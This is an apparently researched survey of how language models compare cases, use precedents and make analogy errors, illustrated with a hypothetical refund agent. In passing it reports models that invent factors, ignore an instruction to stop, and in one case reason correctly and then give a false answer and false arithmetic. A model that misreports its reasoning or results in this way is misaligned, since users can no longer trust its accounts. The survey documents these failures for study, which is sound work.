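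Each test set contained ten past applications and five new ones. The simpler of two methods gave a model the new and past applications in a single prompt and had it predict the outcome. The other used a separate model call for each past application to decide whether it was relevant and which of the new applicant's factors it shared, and a fixed procedure then computed the outcome. The second method did better only when the new application had many factors. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that models can reason this way with a few factors but have trouble as the number grows. This is consistent with gpt-5's drop in performance from one distinction to several.

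The procedure that supplied the correct answers ignores which side a factor favours, so a language model can be marked wrong even if it compared the cases well. Suppose a bank once rejected an applicant with a limited credit history, and a new applicant also has a limited history but has a good relationship with the bank. The procedure rejects her because no past case has shown that the relationship makes a difference. Under the result model, the relationship is a new strength for the side that lost, so the precedent doesn't bind and the bank may approve her.

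*Validate Your Authority* (2026) tests whether models can classify how a later court treated a precedent, for instance by overruling, criticising or distinguishing it. This is useful for checking whether a precedent is still good law. But an agent at a return desk has to find the distinction itself, whereas in those judgments a court has already made it.

### Whether models represent the factors internally

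A model that doesn't mention a factor may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it but not used it. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) searched the activations of three small open models for signs of CATO's factors. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. Zhang and Ashley averaged them over each passage and trained a simple, separate classifier to predict from these averages whether a given factor was present.

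The test passages were two to four sentences long. One language model wrote them, another labelled them, and a third settled disagreements. A human check of 220 passages confirmed the labels on 217.

The classifiers could detect all 26 factors in all three models, with AUC scores from 0.998 to 1.000. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random passage with the factor higher than a random passage without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Zhang and Ashley also split the activations into many components, called features. The best single feature for each factor gave an average AUC of about 0.95, and the best five gave about 0.99. Five features chosen at random did little better than guessing.

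This doesn't show that the models use the factors. A classifier given only each passage's words and pairs of adjacent words, with no model activations, also achieved a nearly perfect AUC. A passage about missing security measures might state that a shared drive had "no access controls", and a classifier could identify the factor from that phrase alone. The activations may therefore reflect a factor's typical wording rather than its legal meaning. Harder passages would help to separate the two. Zhang and Ashley suggest describing security measures taken by somebody other than the plaintiff. The equivalent at a return desk would be a message that describes the shop's display model as heavily used and the customer's own machine as nearly new.

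Even a model that represents the meaning of a factor might not use it when it answers. Testing this requires an intervention, such as suppressing a feature and checking whether the model's output changes. Zhang and Ashley leave that to later work, but their map suggests where to look for mistakes. A lawyer needs to distinguish information that others could reverse-engineer from information that the defendant had actually reverse-engineered, but in the smallest model the same feature was the best single predictor of both factors.

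### Model-written arguments that cite and distinguish cases

The studies described so far had models produce a list or an outcome. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) had eight models write HYPO's three-step argument of citation, response and rebuttal. The models again received lists of CATO factors, this time about 12 per case, for a target case and two precedents. Another model, GPT-4.1, then listed the factors that each argument attributed to each case, and the researchers compared these with the true lists.

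When the cases did support an argument, the models seldom invented factors. The study's score is 100% minus invented factors as a percentage of all the factors in the three cases, and every model scored above 90%. These scores look better than they are because the three cases contain about 36 factors in total. GPT-4o's 99.64% on the standard test means one invented factor in every eight arguments. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, scored 92.39%, which means two or three in every argument.

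Some of the invented factors are real ones assigned to the wrong case. GPT-4o, for example, stated that the defendant in a precedent knew the information was confidential, when only the target case had that factor. An error like this can make a difference between the cases look like a similarity. If the shop's agent wrote that the earlier customer's goods were also heavily used, it would lose its best reason for distinguishing the precedent in request A.

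The models left out factors much more often. On the standard test, GPT-4o mentioned 85% of the available factors and GPT-4o-mini only 42%. Some of the missing factors were distinctions. For example, Llama 3 8B wrote a rebuttal without pointing out that the plaintiff, unlike the one in the opponent's precedent, had restricted what outsiders could do with the secret.

These percentages somewhat overstate the problem. They cover every factor, including those that a good advocate would leave out because they help the other side. Most of the models were also limited to 500 tokens, which is tight for 36 factors with long names, although Zhang and colleagues judged it sufficient. The two reasoning models had 5,000 tokens, including their reasoning, and still omitted 27% and 39% of the factors.

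A companion study, *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025), used about five factors per case and a limit of 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o-mini mentioned 77% of the factors, and Llama 4 Maverick mentioned 93%, up from 54%. Because the study used both fewer factors and a higher token limit, it isn't clear how much each contributed to the improvement.

Even an argument that includes every factor doesn't show how the model reached its decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of models' written reasoning on legal tasks, warns against treating the citations in that reasoning as sufficient evidence that it is faithful. To learn whether the wear affected the decision on request A, a shop would do better to change the wear and see whether the answer changes.

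### Declining to argue when no precedent helps

Zhang, Gray and colleagues also gave the models cases in which neither precedent shared any factor with the target. The prompt included an instruction, marked "IMPORTANT", to report this and stop. GPT-4o did so in 86.67% of the cases, and no other model did so in more than 57%. Three of the eight never stopped. A DeepSeek reasoning model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors, then claimed two that didn't exist.

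In the companion study, GPT-4o never declined under ordinary prompting, whether the precedents had no factors in common with the target or had been won by the wrong side. The difference from 86.67% is probably due in large part to the prompt, whose instruction to decline was weaker and came at the end. The prompt's sample answer also lists two factors that the target case doesn't have, even though the model is supposed to avoid inventing factors. The study also defines a successful refusal as the output "TERMINATE", a word that doesn't appear in the basic prompt as printed, so some models may have declined in other words and received no credit.

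Adding a separate model call to check each argument helped a great deal. The checker first had to determine whether the cited precedent shared any factor with the target and whether the right side had won it. If either check failed, it had to stop the argument. With this step, the four models declined to argue in 73% to 92% of the cases where the wrong side had won the precedent. In cases with no shared factors, the rate varied more, from 13% for GPT-4o to 88% for Llama 4 Maverick.

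That 13% is hard to excuse, because the checker was given both lists and only had to detect that they had nothing in common. An ordinary program would get this right every time. The same is true of Task 3, where the solver produced the correct answers that the models had to match. A return desk that has factor lists for its cases should use a program to find the shared factors and the distinctions, and to stop the agent from citing a precedent that shares nothing relevant with the request.

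A language model is most useful for reading the customer's message, which the program can't do. Santosh and colleagues expect models to make it easier to get expert knowledge into systems like CATO, which has long been a bottleneck. At the return desk, the model would read the request and propose factors, each with the sentence that supports it, and a person could check a sample of them. The model could then consider each distinction separately and explain whether anything in the request answers it. If it finds no answer to the heavy use in request A, the agent can still grant the refund but must give a reason other than the precedent.

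## Errors of analogy in language models and in people

Following an unsuitable precedent is a kind of bad analogy. Psychologists have studied bad analogies in people for decades, and researchers now look for them in language models too.

### Surface and structure

Two problems have *surface similarity* if they involve the same objects and similar wording. They have *structural similarity* if the same relations hold between their parts, especially relations of cause and effect. Suppose a man lives 50 metres from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive there. If he wants his car washed, he must drive, but if he wants to buy a gift card, he may as well walk. The two questions share nearly every word, but only the first requires the car to be there. A question about filling the tank at a nearby petrol station mentions different objects but has the same requirement, so its answer also applies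 to the first question.

According to structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983, people build an analogy by matching relations, and the objects needn't be alike. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) gives the example of electrons in a circuit and passengers in subway tunnels. A resistor reduces the current as a narrow barrier at the entrance reduces the flow of people.

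The return desk's refusal to refund a kettle and a request about worn hiking boots share few words, but heavy use counts against a refund in both. CATO's factors are meant to record this kind of structure, so that comparing cases doesn't depend on how the facts are worded.

### Two ways an analogy can fail

A person may fail to think of a past case that would help, or may think of one that doesn't fit and copy its solution anyway. The shop's agent makes the first mistake if it never finds the kettle refusal. It makes the second if it refunds request A just because the precedent was a refund.

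Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak ran the classic experiments on the first mistake. People read a story about a general attacking a fortress, then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution to both problems is to divide the force and send it in from several directions. In a 1983 experiment, 8 of 28 people solved the medical problem unprompted, and 14 of 28 did with a hint to use the story. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) summarises later research, which found that people recall past cases because of shared surface features, but that whether the old solutions work depends on structure. This helps to explain the second mistake, because the case that comes to mind most easily may not be the one that fits. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam,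 Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) cites Kodak, whose executives successfully modelled their film business on razors and blades but later treated digital images as if they were film.

### Business students and GPT-4

Gick and Holyoak gave people one story and one problem, so nobody had to choose between analogies. Puranam and colleagues used two stories and two problems. In one story, a doctor aims several weak beams of radiation at a tumour from different angles. In the other, shipwrecked sailors report that dolphins pushed them to safety. But dolphins push swimmers in every direction, and only the sailors who reached land survived to report it.

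In the first problem, a factory can't get all its supplies by road alone or by rail alone, and the radiation story suggests splitting them between several routes. In the second, a voluntary training course seemed to raise productivity, but productivity fell when the company made the course compulsory. The reason is the same as in the dolphin story. Employees could drop out of the trial, so the good results came only from those who stayed.

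The participants were 199 business students and 60 separate runs of GPT-4, in its September 2024 version. Each answered one problem, with or without a hint that one of the stories could help. After the hint, they named these stories as their source:

| | Named the right story | Named the wrong story |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 of 92 | 12 of 92 |
| GPT-4 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The hint mentioned only one story, but GPT-4 named both in all but one run. Puranam and colleagues suggest that it used whatever the experimenters supplied because supplying material implies that it is useful. Most agent memory systems create the same situation, because they put retrieved records in the prompt as material that should help.

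GPT-4 solved the problems even when it named the wrong story. After the hint, it solved the factory problem in all 15 runs, compared with 4 of 46 students. It also solved the training problem in 14 of 15 runs without a hint, and never said that it had used the dolphin story. It may well have known about this kind of bias from its training data.

Puranam and colleagues then examined the wrong transfers, in which GPT-4 or a student applied the radiation story to the training problem or the dolphin story to the factory. They judged by hand whether each error came from a surface match or from wrong causal reasoning. GPT-4's errors were overwhelmingly surface matches. In one, the dolphins led it to suggest moving the factory's goods with underwater drones. The students' errors more often came from wrong causal reasoning.

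This contrast is weaker than it sounds. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 compares a blanket training programme to radiation that harms healthy tissue, and the coders classed this as a surface error. A student made almost the same comparison, between radiation that damages surrounding tissue and training that hurts some employees, but the coders classed that error as structural. The students also named a wrong story only 16 times, so there were few human errors to classify. GPT-4 was an old model when the study appeared, and its tendency to use both stories may not carry over to newer models.

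### A dispute over altered alphabets

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu defend their 2023 claim that the ability to solve analogy problems emerged in GPT-3 without specific training. They had found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of these problems. In one kind, the solver sees that *abcd* becomes *abce* and must change *ijkl* in the same way, to *ijkm*.

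Critics suspected that the models relied on similar problems in their training data. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by reordering the alphabet. If *e* and *m* swap places, the letter after *l* is *e*, so replacing the last letter of *ijkl* with the next one gives *ijke* instead of *ijkm*. On simple problems, people still did well with the altered alphabets, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. On more complex problems, both people and models did poorly even with the normal alphabet.

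Webb and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of this work, argued that the models had trouble counting positions in a list, not with analogy. GPT-4 did about as well as people once it could run code to find the positions. Lewis and Mitchell's later paper gives some reason to doubt that explanation, because the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet when asked directly. But some of the disputed problems required moving two places, which is harder, so the two sides may both be partly right.

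Newer models have had little testing of this kind. Donvito and Lieto reported in 2026 that nobody had systematically assessed systems such as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor. The best recent evidence comes from related tests, in which researchers change a familiar problem so that the usual answer is wrong.

### Familiar problems with new answers

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, each with a different answer from the original. Leading models solved nearly all the originals. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Many of the wrong answers repeated the standard solution to the original puzzle.

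Some variants are odd enough to mislead a careful reader too. In a familiar riddle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting wet, because the river is frozen. In the variant, the day is hot and rainy, and the dog crosses without getting any of its fur wet. In one version, the choice is between a frozen river and a bald dog as the more likely explanation. A model that answers "frozen" has overlooked the hot weather, but the intended answer is also a joke, since a bald dog has no fur to get wet. The scores therefore probably overstate how often these models would miss a plain change of fact.

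Reasoning before answering helped a great deal. Of the variants that only one of two ChatGPT models solved, the model that reasoned first solved 48 and the other solved 3.

Models in other tests also tend to repeat a remembered answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) changes the Monty Hall problem, a well-known game-show puzzle in which the contestant should switch doors, so that switching is wrong. Several models still recommended switching. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites maths problems to ask for a different quantity, and models sometimes give the original answer. They do this more often with older problem sets, which are more likely to have been in their training data.

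Familiar words can cause similar errors when a document gives them a special meaning. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked three models questions whose answers depended on such definitions. With real contracts, supplying the definition fixed only about half of the errors. For example, if a shop's policy counts a coffee machine as heavily used after ten hours of running, an agent with that policy in its prompt might still go by the everyday meaning.

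In most of these tests, the misleading pattern comes from the model's training. An agent with a case base also has a specific answer from a past case in its prompt, so a low error rate on these tests wouldn't prove that it can resist a bad precedent.

### Noticing a difference and ignoring it

*ReverseMath* gives an example in which the original answer was 20 and the new one is −1. The model correctly calculated −1, then stated that the number couldn't be negative and used false arithmetic to get back to 20.

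*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make similar errors. Each question is a request for help with an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the error 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5%. Wu and colleagues selected questions that made a model fail, so the results don't measure how often models make these errors in everyday use.

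In some failures, the model pointed out the problem and went along with the plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did this on 13.5% of all questions, GPT-5.5 on 21.7% and GLM-5.1 on 44.0%. When Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying facts without the misleading task, the models usually answered correctly. An agent at the return desk could similarly write that the goods are heavily used and still give a refund because the earlier customer got one. A shop that checks only whether the explanation mentions the wear would miss this error.

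### Missed conditions and imagined ones

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied the car-wash question in more detail. They first measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same about a coffee shop, where the customer doesn't need the car. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, it would recommend driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, all seven models followed roughly this pattern:

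$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Here $s(d)$ is the model's preference for walking over driving at distance $d$, measured as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. The constant $\delta$ is negative, so the need for the car lowers the preference for walking by about the same amount at any distance. For six of the models, this reduction was too small to make them recommend driving at short distances. They switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, depending on the model.

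The models thus treated a strict requirement as one consideration among several. This would be appropriate for heavy use, because the shop's policy lets staff weigh it against the fault. It would be wrong for a strict rule, such as a ban on refunds for opened medicines, which should apply however closely the case resembles an earlier refund.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a change of a few words reverses the right answer. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which is light enough to carry. For each pair, they counted how often a model missed the condition when it applied and how often it acted on the condition when it didn't. The results for four of the ten models, and for the people who checked the scenarios, were:

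| | Missed a condition that applied | Applied a condition that was absent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 39% |
| Human raters | 4% | 10% |

These errors resemble missed and spurious distinctions. All ten models made the spurious kind more often, so a test that included only cases with a real difference would have made them look better than they were. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because the same ratings helped decide which scenarios to keep. The models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. They chose correctly in 73% of those cases, and in at least 92% of cases with other kinds of condition.

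Telling a model to think about conditions rarely helped. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations gave a reliable improvement, of about four percentage points. Another instruction told the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the scenario was unavailable. With that instruction, DeepSeek R1 applied absent conditions 31 percentage points more often and was no better at noticing real ones. A shop that tells its agent to look for reasons to distinguish every precedent could get the same result, with more refusals over differences that don't matter.

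### Mistakes that people make too

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested the common claim that models make such errors because they match patterns while humans reason. They gave 142 people and 46 models short questions about everyday events. One question said that the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, then asked whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models got this right. When the soup was on the table instead, both often still answered "warmer".

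People answered 71% of the questions correctly overall. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek R1 90%, but most of the other models were smaller and many were much weaker. People's answers changed greatly with details that shouldn't have mattered. For example, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

Some of these answers aren't clearly mistakes, since a reader may assume that a story mentions the stove for a reason and that Ali is about to heat the stew. Carelessness also doesn't explain the answers well. When people in a second group later returned to the questions they had missed, they tended to give the same wrong answers and sometimes wrote justifications for them.

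Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Some heads responded mainly to irrelevant content, such as whether Ali stood near a painting or a mountain. Others responded to relations that affect the answer, such as north or south. Disabling the first group made the models' answers less like people's, and had a larger effect than disabling the second group or a random selection of heads. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. The evidence about people is indirect, because similar answers can come from different processes and researchers can't disable parts of a person's reasoning in the same way.

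The study concerns everyday cause and effect, so it doesn't directly contradict Puranam and colleagues' finding that students made fewer surface errors than GPT-4. It does show that a surface error alone isn't evidence of a failure peculiar to machines. To show that a failure is peculiar to machines, researchers would have to give people the same problems, and many tests of models don't include this comparison.

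A return-desk clerk who reviews the agent's refunds may miss the same wear on an item that the agent missed, especially if both start from the description "faulty goods, late return".

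## Deciding a close request with past decisions in view

When the written policy leaves a request open, the precedents in an agent's prompt can affect its decision through their recorded outcomes or through their facts. Yao and colleagues measured the two effects separately in October 2026 and found that they work in opposite directions.

### Evidence for deciding from precedents

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives a reason to expect cases to guide a model better than principles do. It is hard to predict how a model will apply an abstract principle to a new case, but a set of cases with shared features gives it something more specific to extrapolate from.

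In *Case Law Grounding* (2023, presented at a conference in 2025), Chen and Zhang compared decisions based on written rules with decisions based on the 15 most similar past cases and their outcomes. For three Reddit communities, the task was to judge whether a comment should stay up. For two groups of social media users, the task was to rate a post's toxicity from 1 to 5 as the group would. The correct answer was what the community's moderators had done or the average rating the group had given.

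Past cases did better in four of the five groups. They raised accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points when people decided and by 21 to 33 points with GPT-4 Turbo. In the fifth group, a forum about personal disputes called r/AmItheAsshole, neither gain was clearly more than chance. Some tests were small, and people judged only ten comments from r/Coronavirus. The standard for accuracy also favours precedents, because a community's past decisions are a good guide to its other decisions. At a return desk, the policy determines which answers are right, and a past refund can be a mistake.

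In the version that used cases, GPT-4 Turbo looked at one past case at a time and judged only whether it was relevant. A program then chose the most common outcome among the relevant cases. People went through the same steps, but Chen and Zhang also asked them to make their own final decision. In the four groups where counting precedents had beaten the rules, these decisions were not detectably better than decisions from the rules. In r/AmItheAsshole, they did beat the rules, by 20 points. The results are therefore evidence for using the most common outcome among relevant precedents as the answer. Most agents instead put the precedents in a prompt and leave the model to weigh them. Chen and Zhang didn't test this with GPT-4 Turbo because the cases wouldn't fit.

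The selection step also has a weakness. People were supposed to reject a past case if it differed in some critical respect, but under the model's instructions, a past decision was relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one. An agent with that instruction would accept the earlier refund as a precedent for request A despite the heavy use.

### Changing the labels and the facts separately

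Yao and colleagues tested the more common arrangement, with the policy and the precedents in one prompt. Their main experiment used paraphrases of nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, Best Buy's returns policy and the US tax authority's rules for waiving penalties. One of the researchers wrote 310 requests, and the team kept the 65 they counted as close, meaning that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved them in one, two or three of four tries without precedents.

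Each request had six close variants, made by changing one to five facts. The author judged that the policy called for approving three and denying three. Three annotators later checked 20 of the variants without seeing these judgments, and their consensus matched the author's judgment on all 20. The model saw a request with either its three approvable variants or its three deniable ones, and the variants carried APPROVE labels, DENY labels or no labels. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the request, with 390 decisions in each cell.

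| Labels on the three precedents | Deniable facts | Approvable facts |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 73.6% | 44.1% |
| None | 59.2% | 33.1% |
| DENY | 28.7% | 5.6% |

Without precedents, it approved 55.1%.

The label effect is the change in approval when APPROVE replaces DENY and the facts stay the same, averaged over the two columns:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(44.1 - 5.6) + (73.6 - 28.7)] = 41.7$$

The facts effect compares the two cells without labels:

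$$F = 33.1 - 59.2 = -26.1$$

Yao and colleagues report −26.2, which they calculated before rounding. So APPROVE labels make approval much more likely, and precedents that deserve approval make it less likely. The 95% intervals run from 31 to 52 points for the labels and from −40 to −13 for the facts. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 32.7 and −21.0 points. Claude Haiku 5.5 was tested only on labels, using made-up policies, and the effect was 30.9 points.

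In a well-kept case base, the labels fit the facts, so only two of the six cells apply. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests shown alongside correctly labelled approvals and 28.7% of those shown alongside correctly labelled denials. The gap is only 15 points because the two effects partly cancel. A developer who tested only with correct records would conclude that precedents influence decisions only mildly, and might be puzzled that approvals fell below 55.1% in both cases.

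Wrong labels have far more influence than correct ones. The gap between approvals recorded on deniable facts and denials recorded on approvable ones is 68 points. This influence is partly defensible as *a fortiori* reasoning, because a refusal of a stronger claim counts against this one and an approval of a weaker claim supports it, while correct labels don't support this inference. If most approvable variants are stronger claims than the request and most deniable ones are weaker, the table roughly follows the result model. But that model assumes that past decisions are binding, and here the written rules were supposed to override them.

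### Three changed labels in a Steam refund

Yao and colleagues' main example is a request from the customer who lost a game's co-op mode after 3 hours of play. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved it in one of six tries. The precedents were three variants that warrant denial: the banned player, the game played for 120 hours, and a request to refund in-game currency. With these labeled DENY, DeepSeek approved the original request in none of six tries. When Yao and colleagues changed the labels to APPROVE and left everything else the same, it approved the request in all six.

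Two of those three approvals broke the written rules. The paraphrased policy excludes in-game purchases in other companies' games, and an account banned from a game loses the right to a refund for it. An agent at a return desk should treat such records as errors. DeepSeek had both rules in its prompt but cited the two approvals as support for a discretionary refund.

This request doesn't show the facts effect, because DeepSeek approved it in none of six tries with either set of unlabelled precedents. Approval was already close to zero, so it could hardly fall further.

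### Why approvable precedents count against a request

The approvable variants of the Steam request differ from it only in playing time. Theirs range from 40 minutes to an hour and a half, so the customer's 3 hours stand out in comparison. Yao and colleagues offer two interpretations of what happens with requests like this.

On one reading, the model uses the precedents to infer what the request lacks, which is close to what distinguishing a precedent requires. This would help with request A, where an earlier refund on nearly new goods would make the wear more noticeable. But the model may treat any missing feature as relevant, such as the prompt report in request B, whether or not it matters under the policy.

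On the other reading, strong precedents raise the standard. A request looks weak next to three good ones, just as an average essay looks worse after three excellent ones, and no particular missing fact explains the drop.

Yao and colleagues had three annotators judge 40 of the requests from the policy alone. The annotators reached a consensus to approve 19 and deny 20, and found too little information to decide the last. The facts effect was −24.6 points on requests they would approve and −23.3 on the rest, so it did not only correct approvals that were too generous. Good precedents also moved the model away from the right answer on many requests that deserved approval. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from −25 to +24 points, so the effect could still be much stronger in one group.

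The annotations can't show which of the two readings is right, because both predict an effect on approvable requests. A model can detect that a request lacks something even when a careful person would approve it anyway, and a higher bar would lower approval for every kind of request. Yao and colleagues haven't run the test that would decide between the readings, which would use approvable precedents that reveal nothing the request lacks. If approval still fell, the bar must have risen.

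Approvable variants caused most of the effect. A separate run compared each set of precedents with a database search that returned no cases. Unlabelled approvable variants lowered approval by 22.3 points, while deniable variants raised it by 6.7 points, which could be chance. A return desk that shows its agent only past refunds may therefore make the agent stricter if the labels don't outweigh the facts.

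### Precedents from a different request

Few records in most case bases are as similar to the target request as a close variant is. Yao and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with close variants of a different request under the same policy.

| Precedents shown | Label effect | Facts effect |
|---|---|---|
| Close variants of the request itself | +42.7 | −29.0 |
| Close variants of another request | +9.0 | −22.3 |

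The label effect shrank by about four fifths, and its interval just reached zero. The facts effect remained clear. The model apparently discounts the outcome of a less similar case but still compares the request with that case's facts.

The facts effect averaged −18.4 points across the approvals, denials and unlabelled cases from other requests. Combined with the figures in the table, this implies a facts effect of about −16.5 points in the two labelled rows. The labels add back 9.0 points, so correctly labelled approvals would make DeepSeek about 7 points less likely to approve than correctly labelled denials would. This estimate is too uncertain to establish the direction of the difference, but it shows that an agent won't necessarily favour the outcomes it retrieves.

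An agent with a few dozen past cases will mostly retrieve loosely related ones, whose labels have little influence. With a hundred thousand cases, it will often find a near-copy, so a single wrong label becomes more dangerous. Request A differs from its precedent in one listed factor, so it is much closer to the first row of the table than the second.

These comparisons don't fully isolate similarity, because another request's variants also involve different facts and sometimes different rules. The comparisons also don't decide between the two readings of the facts effect. In 52 of the 65 requests, the other request's approvable variants relied only on rules that the request's own variants also used, so those precedents could still reveal what the request lacked.

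### Requests that are not close

Labels seem to matter less when the answer is clearer. Yao and colleagues paired 72 requests from outside their selection with precedents that belonged to other requests. DeepSeek had always approved or always denied most of these 72. Labels changed their approval by 4.0 points, compared with 11.5 for the close requests in the same experiment. The smaller effect narrowly missed the criterion the researchers had set in advance. Across the whole experiment, approval didn't change detectably for requests that DeepSeek always denied without precedents.

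But nobody tested these clearer requests with their own close variants, whose labels have the most influence. Luna gave the same answer in all six tries without precedents on 45 of the 65 requests, yet the labels on their close variants still changed its approval rate by 27 points. These requests had been hard for DeepSeek, so they may be closer on the merits than Luna's consistent answers suggest. Even so, a shop can't assume that precedents won't change an answer just because the agent gives it consistently without them.

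Precedents may also show a model how to apply a rule. In another test, the answer followed from one calculation, such as counting days to check a 14-day limit. DeepSeek got 79.9% of these requests right without precedents, 93.8% with correctly labelled precedents and 81.2% with wrongly labelled ones. The gap between correct and wrong labels may be due to chance. A shop would do better to count the days with ordinary code and give the agent the result.

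### Letting the model think first

Switching on DeepSeek's reasoning step reduced the label effect on the made-up policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points, which is still large. It also lowered the approval rate without precedents from 54.4% to 25.0%, so many requests that had been close were now likely denials. Part of the smaller label effect may come from this general strictness. Luna and Haiku ran with their default reasoning settings, and both showed a label effect of about 31 points on the same policies.

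The label effect stayed between 41 and 46 points whether the past cases came from the user, the assistant or a database search, so moving the cases to another part of the conversation is unlikely to help.

### Re-deciding stored cases before showing them

One way to address wrong labels is to check them. Yao and colleagues had a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, without seeing the stored label, and showed the new decision in place of that label. They tested four versions, using DeepSeek and Haiku as the checker for each of two methods. The first method used a separate call for every retrieved case. The second screened all three cases together, then used separate calls only for those the checker was unsure about or that matched the request especially well.

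Yao and colleagues reversed up to half of the labels in a store of 468 cases under made-up policies. Their planned score measured how far DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the wrong labels it was given, compared with its decisions from a clean store. With a quarter of the labels reversed at random and no checker, the score was 15.7 points. They had aimed to cut this by at least 70%. The four checkers cut it by an estimated 31% to 50%, and chance could explain each of these reductions.

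The checkers' own mistakes are part of that result. If a checker calls a deniable case approvable, the agent sees a wrong label that wasn't in the store. The planned score counts any resulting shift against the checker, which is reasonable, since a customer who gets the wrong answer doesn't care where the wrong label came from. But the score doesn't show how much of the original damage the check repaired. For that, the researchers did an unplanned analysis that counts only movement in the direction of the reversed labels:

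| What the agent sees | Shift, 25% reversed at random | Shift, 25% reversed among the top matches | Accuracy where the rules fix the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored labels | 18.3 | 40.2 | 94.7% |
| Stored labels, with an instruction to re-derive each decision | 10.8 | 39.2 | 97.0% |
| Stored labels, majority of four decisions | 17.6 | 43.1 | 97.7% |
| Facts only | 2.9 | 16.7 | 96.2% |
| Labels re-decided by DeepSeek, one call per case | −2.0 | 4.9 | 97.0% |
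| Labels re-decided by Haiku, one call per case | 3.9 | 9.8 | 96.2% |
| No precedents | 7.8 | 18.6 | 89.4% |

The shifts are in percentage points, and the accuracy figures come from the test with random errors. By this measure, re-deciding removed most of the damage. It helped most when the wrong labels were on the cases the search ranked highest. In that case, asking the model to re-derive the old decisions while their labels were still visible hardly helped. A majority vote didn't help either, because all four decisions relied on the same wrong labels.

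A shift in this table isn't always an error caused by bad records, as the row without precedents shows. An agent that sees no past cases can't copy a wrong label, but it also can't be influenced by the correct ones, and that alone changes some decisions.

Re-deciding also changed decisions that needed no repair. With a completely clean store, the agent's decisions differed from those made with the stored labels 22% to 30% of the time, depending on the checker. Repeating a decision with the stored labels changed it 15% of the time. The increase over that 15% was clearly more than chance for only one of the four checkers, and it remains uncertain for the other three.

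A more basic problem with the remedy is that a return desk shows past decisions to record how its staff have used their discretion. If a model re-decides the old cases and the agent sees those answers instead, it learns only what a model would have done. In this experiment, the stored cases had clear answers, and DeepSeek had already confirmed many of the labels, which gave it an advantage as a checker. When a refund is discretionary, a disagreement between the checker and the record may mean that the record is wrong or that the staff are more generous than the model. It would be better to send such a disagreement to a person than to replace the label automatically. Keeping wrong outcomes out of the stored cases would reduce the need for this check.

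### A model and human judges on the same appeal

In experiments, precedent has had surprisingly little influence on human judges, so they may not be a good standard for how closely a model should follow it. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendants' characteristics.

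Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared the 31 judges with 91 law students. The students' decisions, unlike the judges', depended on the law and not on sympathy. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. They tried several prompts to make it act more like the judges. According to their summary, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

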